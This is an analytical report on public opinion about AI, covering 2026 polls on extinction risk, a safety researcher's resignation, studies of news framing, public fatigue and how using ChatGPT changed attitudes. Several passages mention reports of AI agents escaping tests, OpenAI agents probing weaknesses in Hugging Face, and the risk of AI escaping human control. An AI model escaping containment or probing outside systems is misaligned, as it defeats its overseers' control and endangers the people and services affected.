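The most dramatic result came from a poll that Public First conducted for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. It asked 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the combined 63% as "terrified", though that total includes the 26% who called the risk moderate.

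"Terrified" is too strong, because about two in five of that majority had rated the risks "moderate", a natural answer for someone with no firm view. Answers to the poll's policy question also suggest calmer concern. Given a choice, 48% said AI was already good enough and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for the benefits.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll results published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. They were responding to the idea that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and the words "could" and "potentially" make it easy to agree. Most Americans were already uneasy in March, when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 80% very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, again with 38% very concerned.

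Even after a month of news about AI agents escaping tests, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. A CBS News poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

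The last of these polls came from the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported it on 8 October. Most Americans already held this view before the September warnings. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) had reported a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May, months before Coxon resigned. The two polls differ too much to show that the share fell.

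The table separates the repeated questions from those with no known earlier reading.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What people said | Result | Earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | AI is having a negative impact on society | 39% | 36% in August |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 53% | 55% in March, 44% in April 2025 |
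| YouGov | September | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | None known |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | None known |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% | None known |

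The repeated questions show a much less dramatic change. Reuters called its 39% the highest since Ipsos began asking in March. If Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had not changed, the latest of the seven readings would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of being the highest. Only 11% thought AI was having a positive impact, and the remaining half were unsure or did not answer, so a good many people had yet to make up their minds.

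The share expecting harm in answer to Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question barely changed and, if anything, fell. The large increase had come earlier. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that the share had risen 11 points in a year. Over the same period, the share telling Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup's increase, from 31% to 39%, also came before September, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 held the negative view.

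In the same survey, Gallup (2026) found that for several kinds of task, more Americans than a year before thought AI performed about as well as people, rather than better. Americans had become more negative about AI but less impressed by it, so awe at what the newest models could do probably did not cause the shift in opinion between 2025 and 2026.

The September warnings probably added to this. YouGov reported that American concerns were rising quickly, based on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar change in Britain after the same week's warnings. Answers to Quinnipiac's harm question did not change, but it asked people about their own day-to-day lives, and someone can come to believe that AI might end civilisation without expecting it to make their daily life worse. Monmouth had found much the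 same combination in January 2023.

### A change among liberals

The largest shift in the table is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 and that conservatives have hardly moved since. If liberals make up 25% to 30% of adults and moderates did not change their minds, the shift among liberals would have raised national extinction concern by 4 or 5 points, from 46% in April 2023 to about 50%. This is an estimate, not a YouGov result, and a change among moderates could easily move it several points either way.

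The comparison covers three years, so it would also be a mistake to credit that shift to Coxon. A survey on a related question suggests that much of the change between the parties came earlier. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%, so the shift between the parties is not visible in the national figure.

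The obvious explanation is that people think better of a powerful technology when their own party governs, as Jones suggested for his daily surveys. Trump promoted AI and played down the warnings, which gave his supporters a reason to discount them and his opponents a reason to take them seriously. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

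The gap is narrower on other questions. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60% of Trump's. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Republicans seem to share much of the worry but to rate the risk as less serious. Even so, September 2026 differs from 2023, when concern rose in both parties together.

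### Why this resignation and not the others?

People had resigned from AI companies over safety before, some of them far better known than Coxon. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, left in May 2024 amid disputes about safety. So did Jan Leike, who wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg compared how far their posts had spread.

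| Who resigned | Company | Date | Views of the post on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

X counts how often it displays a post, not how many people read it, and the three figures cover different lengths of time. But these problems could not explain a sixteenfold difference, let alone a hundredfold one. Coxon's argument was much like the earlier ones, so Lichtenberg looks for the cause in the audience and in how the post spread.

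The first explanation is that Americans were already angry about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Three organisations that track opinion on data centres found that it shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre in their area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear power stations.

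The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. According to Lichtenberg, Sharma's warning came just as opinion was turning, while Coxon's reached people who already had a grievance against the same companies.

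This plausibly explains why a post spread, since people who resent a data centre for raising their electricity bills will happily share a message that its owners are reckless. It explains less well why people might fear extinction. In the Annenberg surveys of 2026, opposition to local data centres rose sharply, but the share expecting AI to harm the country did not. The backlash also crossed party lines, so if anger about electricity bills readily turned into fear for humanity, conservatives should have become more fearful too. Their concern about extinction was no higher than in 2023.

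The events of 2023 also show that people can become concerned about AI without resenting data centres. Lichtenberg writes that Hinton's warning that year had to succeed on its own merits, because AI was then "mostly a story of astonishment" and there was no backlash to build on. The lack of a backlash may explain why Hinton's departure did not spread online as Coxon's post did. Yet general concern rose by 14 points in 2023, more than any national tracking question is known to have moved in September 2026.

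Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, the self-reinforcing process that Kuran and Sunstein described. A cascade can start for a trivial reason, such as which large accounts shared a post first or when the site's software promoted it. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma or Hinton.

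This explanation would fit almost any outcome. If Leike's post had drawn the 100 million views, a cascade would have explained that as well. But polls can check one implication. If people repeat a claim partly to fit in, they should agree with it more in public than when a pollster asks them privately. September seems to fit this pattern. X displayed Coxon's post more than 100 million times, and senators from both parties took up the subject, but Quinnipiac's tracking question showed no increase, and the increase in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was small enough to be due to chance. The news had reached people by then, since 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight.

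Two other differences matter at least as much. One is that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public while still working at Anthropic. Besides Hubinger, the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Deep Blue's builders had been among the first to reassure people in 1997 that it could only play chess, whereas in 2026 some of the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed. The heads of the companies then joined them in asking for a slowdown.

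In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who spoke of AI killing humanity meant it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. Yet a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are consistent, because people can distrust a company's promises and still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

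The second difference is that Coxon's readers had already heard of an AI system escaping from its makers, which worried readers had to imagine when Leike resigned in 2024. Details were still coming out. On 16 September, a week after Coxon resigned, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had looked for weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack. Birkland's condition, a plausible initial case that an event reveals something bad, was therefore much easier to meet than in 2024.

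It is impossible to tell from a single case whether the incidents, the colleagues' support or a settled majority against data centres mattered most. All three were present in September 2026 and absent in February, when Sharma resigned.

### After September

There are fewer polls after the beginning of October, and they do not show whether concern lasted. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so the party gap remained. Fortune also reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, although few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

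Even if people became more afraid in September, AI did not become a leading political issue. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first in Gallup's midterm poll at the end of October.

No known poll from November or early December with published figures repeats the September questions about extinction or harm. Pew Research Center (2026) last asked about general concern in June. Another poll matters because the concern recorded in September may fade, as fear of extinction did after the warnings of 2023.

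## How news coverage framed releases, and whether the public grew tired

Ten newspapers in Europe and the United States together ran 44 headlines about AI in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 446 the following May, according to *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024). American concern jumped at about the same time, but studies of the coverage and its readers only partly support the idea that the news frightened people.

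### Turning articles into numbers

In a content analysis, researchers sample news by outlet, date and search terms. People or software then label each article, headline or paragraph, for instance as optimistic or pessimistic, and the researchers count the labels.

Findings about news coverage depend on which articles are sampled and how many. A search for "AI", for example, also finds stories about Air India. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) started with 48,201 articles and kept only 8,924 after filtering out those that were not really about AI. People can judge a small sample more carefully, but a few odd articles can change the result. The comparison of Chinese and American reports on AlphaGo summarised in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) covered only 27 articles from China and 30 from the United States.

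Software can label thousands of articles but often misses their context. Sanguinetti and Palomo give the example of a headline in *El País* about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women, which even a person would struggle to call positive or negative. Researchers therefore check a sample of the labels against a human reader's. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

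Alpha is 1 if the labels always match and about 0 if they match no more often than chance would produce.

Even perfectly accurate labels on news articles would not show who read or believed a story, or whether journalists shaped public opinion or reflected it.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and found just over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which of a list of hopes and fears it expressed, including the fear of losing control of powerful AI, as in the *Terminator* films.

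Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present in a paragraph if at least one of three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, it found every case they knew of, but about one in five of the paragraphs it picked out did not belong. Requiring two votes removed those errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They preferred the looser rule because some fears were rare, such as loss of control, which came up only 231 times in thirty years.

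Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. AI's share of the newspaper's coverage was lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

Fast and Horvitz report no surge in these fears in the years of Deep Blue's match (1997) or Watson's (2011), although chess became one of the keywords most closely tied to AI in the late 1990s. The 2013 article they quote about Watson is about helping doctors make diagnoses. But 231 mentions in thirty years is fewer than eight a year, so a burst of fear after Deep Blue might have amounted to only a handful of articles. It could also have appeared in other publications, since the most alarmed writing about the match was in *Newsweek* and the *Weekly Standard*.

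The rise in coverage from 2009 came after progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where computer scientists discussed the risk of losing control of AI. No famous match preceded it. Horvitz had helped lead that discussion, though he and Fast call the cause of the rise unclear. If the story did contribute, a few worried experts did more to increase the paper's coverage of AI than Deep Blue had.

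Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in fear of losing control in Reddit posts about AI between 2010 and 2015. This is some evidence that the public mood changed along with the newspaper's coverage, although people who discuss AI on Reddit are not typical readers.

### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure what they call AI anxiety in headlines, the impression that AI is an alien force that acts by itself and is beyond anyone's understanding. This is narrower than negative coverage. They collected 1,682 headlines from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, and combined nine features of each headline into an index from 0 to 10. A headline scored higher if it described AI as performing a human action, mentioned a danger such as AI escaping control, asked a question, talked about the future or named no particular person or place.

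| Newspapers | AI headlines after ChatGPT, compared with before | Change in anxiety index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five national | 5.4 times as many | −7% |
| Five regional | 4.7 times as many | +61% |
| All ten | 5.2 times as many | +11% |

The regional figure overstates how much the papers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, in Spain, had the lowest anxiety score of all ten. By a rough calculation from the published counts, it supplied about three quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT but only a third afterwards, when papers such as the *Manchester Evening News* began covering AI. That shift would have raised the regional average even if no paper had changed its style.

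The index also began to fall in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release and the open letter calling for a pause, while the number of headlines kept growing. If news coverage drove the rise in American concern that year, the amount of coverage may have mattered more than how anxious the headlines were. But only two of the ten newspapers were American, and several of the nine features, such as questions and pronouns, are signs of clickbait rather than anxiety.

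On a separate measure of emotion, negative feeling in the headlines rose by 59% and positive feeling fell by 26%, though positive headlines remained more common. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins found that 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023 also swung between great promise and serious danger. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study which found that reporting in leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil was more critical than people had assumed.

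North American readers got more warnings about AI than readers elsewhere, largely because their news was more negative in general. Piper and Pearman used two language models to label articles from 12 English-language news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024. In North America, about 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of other articles from the same outlets. In China, India and the Middle East, 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but that gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' generally negative tone.

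The "other articles" turned up in the search for AI but were not about it, so they are not a fair sample of all news. The two models also often produced different words for the same article's lesson, although human readers judged most of the words relevant.

### What Dutch readers took from the news

To find out whether coverage changes minds, researchers need to know what particular people read and what they thought before and after. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues came close to this in the Netherlands with *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025). A moral panic is a period of intense, mostly hostile public discussion that exaggerates a threat. Theories of such panics usually give the news media a leading role, but few researchers had tested that on the audience.

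Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by eleven Dutch news brands between January and October 2023. Software translated the sentences about ChatGPT into English and labelled each one negative, neutral or positive. Its labels for 100 sentences agreed well with a human reader's (alpha = 0.78). An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

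Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. Those who had heard of ChatGPT rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much it would affect society and whether it would make society worse or better.

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society (1 none, 7 large) | Direction (1 worse, 7 better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
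| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

The panel members had also reported how many days a week they usually read each newspaper or news site. To estimate how much ChatGPT news each person had seen, Dubèl and colleagues multiplied those days by the number of ChatGPT articles each outlet had published in the four weeks before the survey, then added up the results. Someone who read a paper six days a week when it had run 10 articles, and a website two days a week when it had run 30, would score 6 × 10 + 2 × 30 = 120. The researchers then took the logarithm of this score so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate. Multiplying each outlet's part of the sum by its average tone measures how positive or negative that news was. If the paper averaged −0.2 and the website +0.1,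 the total would be −12 + 6 = −6.

Researchers found no moral panic in the news. Coverage grew at first and then gradually declined, its overall tone was stable, and the share of negative sentences fell slightly. They found no moral panic among the public either. On average, people expected ChatGPT to make society slightly worse, but they were no more pessimistic in the autumn than in January.

News helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 45% of people with fairly low news exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 54% of those with fairly high exposure. But neither the tone of the news nor the strength of its wording had a detectable effect on what people thought ChatGPT would do to society, and the estimates are precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. A typical difference in exposure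 to negative news probably changed people's ratings of whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better by no more than about a tenth of a point.

Between the winter and spring surveys, the worse-or-better rating in the table fell by about a quarter of a point, too much to be sampling error. Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more positive views, but their model predicts each answer from the same person's previous one, so that trend leaves out the first drop. GPT-4 and the open letter came out around the time of the spring survey, and people may have reacted to them. The survey also included many people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and may have been gloomier to begin with. The rating had recovered by the summer, when Pew found that concern among Americans had risen 14 points.

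Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge that they asked about reading habits only once and did not know which articles participants had opened. Measurement errors like these tend to hide real effects. The researchers also acknowledge that, because no panic occurred, the study cannot show what newspapers do during one.

### When an article does change minds

An American experiment in May 2024 had a very different result. Researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 adults to three groups. The first read a made-up news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. The second read a matching article on the risks in the same areas, including the possibility that students would stop learning to write. The third read only a short definition of AI.

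Everyone then rated the likely impact of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). People who read about benefits gave ratings 0.4 points higher than those who read only the definition, while the ratings of people who read about risks were 0.8 points lower. The article about risks also reduced support for developing AI, increased support for federal regulation and slightly lowered trust in science in general. The article about benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

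These are large effects for a few minutes' reading, but the conditions favoured them. People answered right after reading a one-sided article. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and this rule did not apply to the people who were given no article.

Much shorter messages have much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier American experiment, had people read a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 59% among those told that it could solve many of the world's problems, 55% among those told that it could spell the end of humanity, and 58% among those told neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that framing can also change views on one narrow issue, AI's environmental impact.

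The Dutch and American results can both be true. The experiment measured the effect of reading a whole one-sided article, whereas ordinary readers skip most articles and see a mix of good and bad news in the rest. An article's effect may also fade. If it initially lowered a person's rating by 0.8 points and the effect halved each week, only 0.05 points would remain after four weeks.

Dubèl and colleagues compared people who read different outlets. If every outlet covered ChatGPT in much the same way and made all readers slightly more worried, this comparison would show no difference. The effect would appear only as a change in everyone's answers over time, which could not be separated from the effects of everything else that happened in 2023.

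The Dutch finding on everyday news is not conclusive. In an American panel, Brewer (2022) found that the amount of technology news people used predicted how their support for AI changed. But people choose their own news, and the opinions of those who follow technology closely may have been about to change anyway.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the news-framing explanation. A frightening article can make readers more worried for at least a few minutes, but there is little sign that differences in everyday coverage had a lasting effect.

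### Is the public tired of AI?

If people tire of novelty, each release should get less coverage and fewer searches than the one before, and equally large advances should provoke weaker reactions over time. Unlike the issue-attention cycle, this kind of fatigue doesn't require an earlier period of alarm.

The long record does not fit the idea that the public grew tired of AI releases. AI's share of *New York Times* coverage was higher after Watson's victory than before Deep Blue's, and it was still rising when AlphaGo played. ChatGPT came months after the image generators and attracted far more attention than any of them. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that by February 2023 ChatGPT was more popular on Google than Taylor Swift.

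The comparison with a pop star was necessary because Google publishes relative search volumes, not the number of searches. Its figures for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. Public interest seldom starts and stops so abruptly, so something other than growing concern may have caused the rise.

There is better evidence of public fatigue after ChatGPT's release. Dutch coverage of ChatGPT peaked before the end of 2023, though by then journalists also had rival chatbots to write about. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the business news site Capital Brief called the general response "a little cooler" than the one to GPT-4. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* said the new model seemed "just fine" compared with the "head-turning" advances of GPT-3 and GPT-4. But these are commentators' impressions, and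 people who complain that a new model is not impressive enough are disappointed, which is nearly the opposite of being tired of novelty.

### Tired, or used to small steps?

A weaker reaction could also mean that each release was less surprising. On a scale that combines several leading tests, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. That is a gain of 44 points in 29 months. By then, at least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4. Someone who tried a new model every two months would have seen an average gain of about 3 points each time, compared with 44 for someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

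ChatGPT benefited from a long gap between major models. GPT-3 came out 34 months before GPT-4, and most people had used nothing like it when ChatGPT appeared. According to Obsolete, the model behind ChatGPT was already nearly a year behind the best technology, but that didn't matter to people who were seeing years of progress at once. After GPT-4, competing companies released models almost as soon as they had trained them, so the releases came too close together to astonish people.

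A sudden change should distinguish the two accounts. People who are tired of AI should react weakly even to a shock, whereas people who have got used to small steps should still react strongly to a large one. Investors reacted strongly to the shock of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but they had money at stake and don't represent the public. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would be to show GPT-5's work to a random sample of people and compare those who had used chatbots all along with those who had last tried one in 2023.

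Polling from September 2026 makes it very hard to believe the strong form of the tiredness claim, that after years of announcements the public can no longer be roused about AI at all. Almost four years after ChatGPT, more than two thirds of Americans had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac University Poll from the end of that month, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned about human survival. The polls are much less clear about how far concern had risen, but the strong claim fails even if concern had only held steady, because a tired public should have stopped paying attention.

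Journalists had not lost interest either. In October, the Associated Press reported that the risk of AI escaping human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", was becoming a more pressing concern.

News coverage that September was about incidents and warnings rather than a new product. So people may well still have grown tired of hearing that the latest model is the best yet, but pay attention when someone who built it says it frightens them.

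## GPT-3, ChatGPT and the effect of using a system yourself

For most of 2022, developers could pay to use language models nearly as capable as ChatGPT, but few other people knew that such models existed. At the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chat service, and within weeks AI was a subject of everyday conversation. This pair of cases is the closest to a controlled comparison, because access to the technology expanded enormously with little change in the technology itself.

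It is largely true that AI became a public subject once people could use it themselves. This is easily confused with the claim that using AI made people afraid of it, which most of the evidence goes against.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced an earlier language model, GPT-2, in February 2019 but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company instead released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

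GPT-2 continued the text a person gave it, one word or part of a word at a time. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. On other subjects, it drifted off topic or described fires burning underwater.

OpenAI's refusal to release its language model attracted more attention than the model itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. EFF, a digital rights group, agreed that convincing machine-written text deserved a debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

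Ordinary people could soon try GPT-2 anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a website, TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could type some words and have one of the released versions continue them. OpenAI published the full model in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

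GPT-2 came with a warning from its makers, alarming headlines and a public website, yet there is no sign that it caused lasting fear. The evidence is thin, since nobody seems to have polled the public about it. Answers to Gallup's question about jobs becoming obsolete stayed flat, but someone worried about fake news would have had no reason to answer it differently. GPT-2 is also a weak test of how people react to an AI system they can use for practical tasks, because visitors to the website could do little except watch it produce rambling text.

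### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a model this large could pick up a new task from a few examples, with no further training. For example, given a faulty sentence, a corrected version of it and another faulty sentence, GPT-3 corrected the second one. It correctly answered 65% of the analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, compared with 57% for the average applicant, but it could not reverse the letters of a word.

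GPT-3's prose could already pass for a person's. Brown and colleagues gave the model the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories and had it write articles of about 200 words. They then asked about 80 Americans whether a person or a machine had written each article they read. The readers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, compared with 86% for a deliberately bad model. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports a similar test in which untrained readers were right 57.9% of the time about GPT-2 and 49.9% about GPT-3.

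Few people had a chance to be fooled or impressed by GPT-3. OpenAI offered it through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and at first admitted developers from a waiting list. After OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, people in most countries could sign up and type into a web page called the Playground, but they had to pay once a free trial ran out.

GPT-3 also needed careful prompting. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. A developer could fix that by adding three real articles to the prompt as examples, but a curious member of the public would probably have given up.

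### The Guardian's robot

GPT-3's best-known piece of writing appeared in the *Guardian* in September 2020, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Laura Smith called the headline startling in *California Magazine* the following year. The article itself was meant to be soothing. It told readers not to worry and said that AI would not destroy humans.

GPT-3 took that position because its instructions told it to. The instructions also included Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. The Next Web (2020) objected that GPT-3 had written eight essays, from which the editors chose and joined the best parts. The *Guardian* did not publish the originals in full, so readers could not easily judge how much of the quality came from the editing. Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece* (2020) reports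 that the editor was impressed but thought human journalists had nothing to fear.

No known poll measured how readers reacted. Readers who suspected that the editors had thrown away pages of nonsense had no way to check, because they could not ask GPT-3 a question themselves. Two years later, anyone who doubted a newspaper's account of ChatGPT could check it in a minute by trying the system.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

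OpenAI made GPT-3 easier to use by training it to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method. Contractors, about 40 in all, first wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score that would predict those rankings. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

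1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 88%. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to give high-scoring answers more often, similar to how it later rewarded o1 for correct solutions.

The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user supplies, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

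ChatGPT added conversation, so users could ask a follow-up question or complain about an answer instead of rewriting their whole request. It was also free to use. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote both sides of sample dialogues, and the company mixed these with InstructGPT's training data. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022.

OpenAI's staff did not regard ChatGPT as a leap in capability. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and John Schulman added that the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard tests. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology" but that the public's reaction was totally different.

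They may have understated the change a little. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that OpenAI released a better model for developers at almost the same time as ChatGPT. Unlike its predecessor, that model had been through the full reinforcement learning process. OpenAI's launch example also shows a difference in quality. When someone asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then imagined how he would have reacted to smartphones.

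Even so, people who had worked with these models for months did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. A report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes on his blog describes a betting pool among OpenAI employees on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users in five days. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it", according to Willison (2025).

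Comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT can't show which change mattered most, because OpenAI made several at once. Earlier products had offered some of them separately. TalktoTransformer was open to anyone, but it ran GPT-2, which did not follow instructions. The Playground had models that did, but it charged for them and looked like a tool for programmers. Neither product became widely known, so the public may have needed a useful model, a familiar way to talk to it and free access, all together.

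Anyone could already use the image generators, but they had not become a national topic. ChatGPT did, though most people had not used it. Between mid-April and early May 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people in Britain whether they had used ChatGPT, and 82% said they never had. A minority, including many journalists, teachers and students, had tried it and had something to say about it, which was apparently enough to make AI a public subject even for people who did not use it.

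### What happened when people had to use it

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested the effect of using ChatGPT in an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use it for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it.

The first task was to improve a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work. Participants then judged how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, one for and one against a universal basic income. Finally, they answered three questions about a difficult passage, adapted from an American law school admission test. The survey took a typical participant 28 minutes. YouGov, which ran it, paid double its normal rate and promised a bonus to the best tenth of each group.

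Everyone then answered questions about AI. The table shows how many agreed with each statement or, for the two about jobs, thought it likely to come true within five years.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% | −8.3 |
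| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% | +7.5 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19% | 16% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9% | 9% | +0.2 |

The first four differences are too large to be chance. The last two could be chance, and the estimates make it unlikely that using ChatGPT raised either fear about jobs by more than about 4 points. Before collecting any data, Haslberger and colleagues had publicly registered the opposite predictions, that users would be more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

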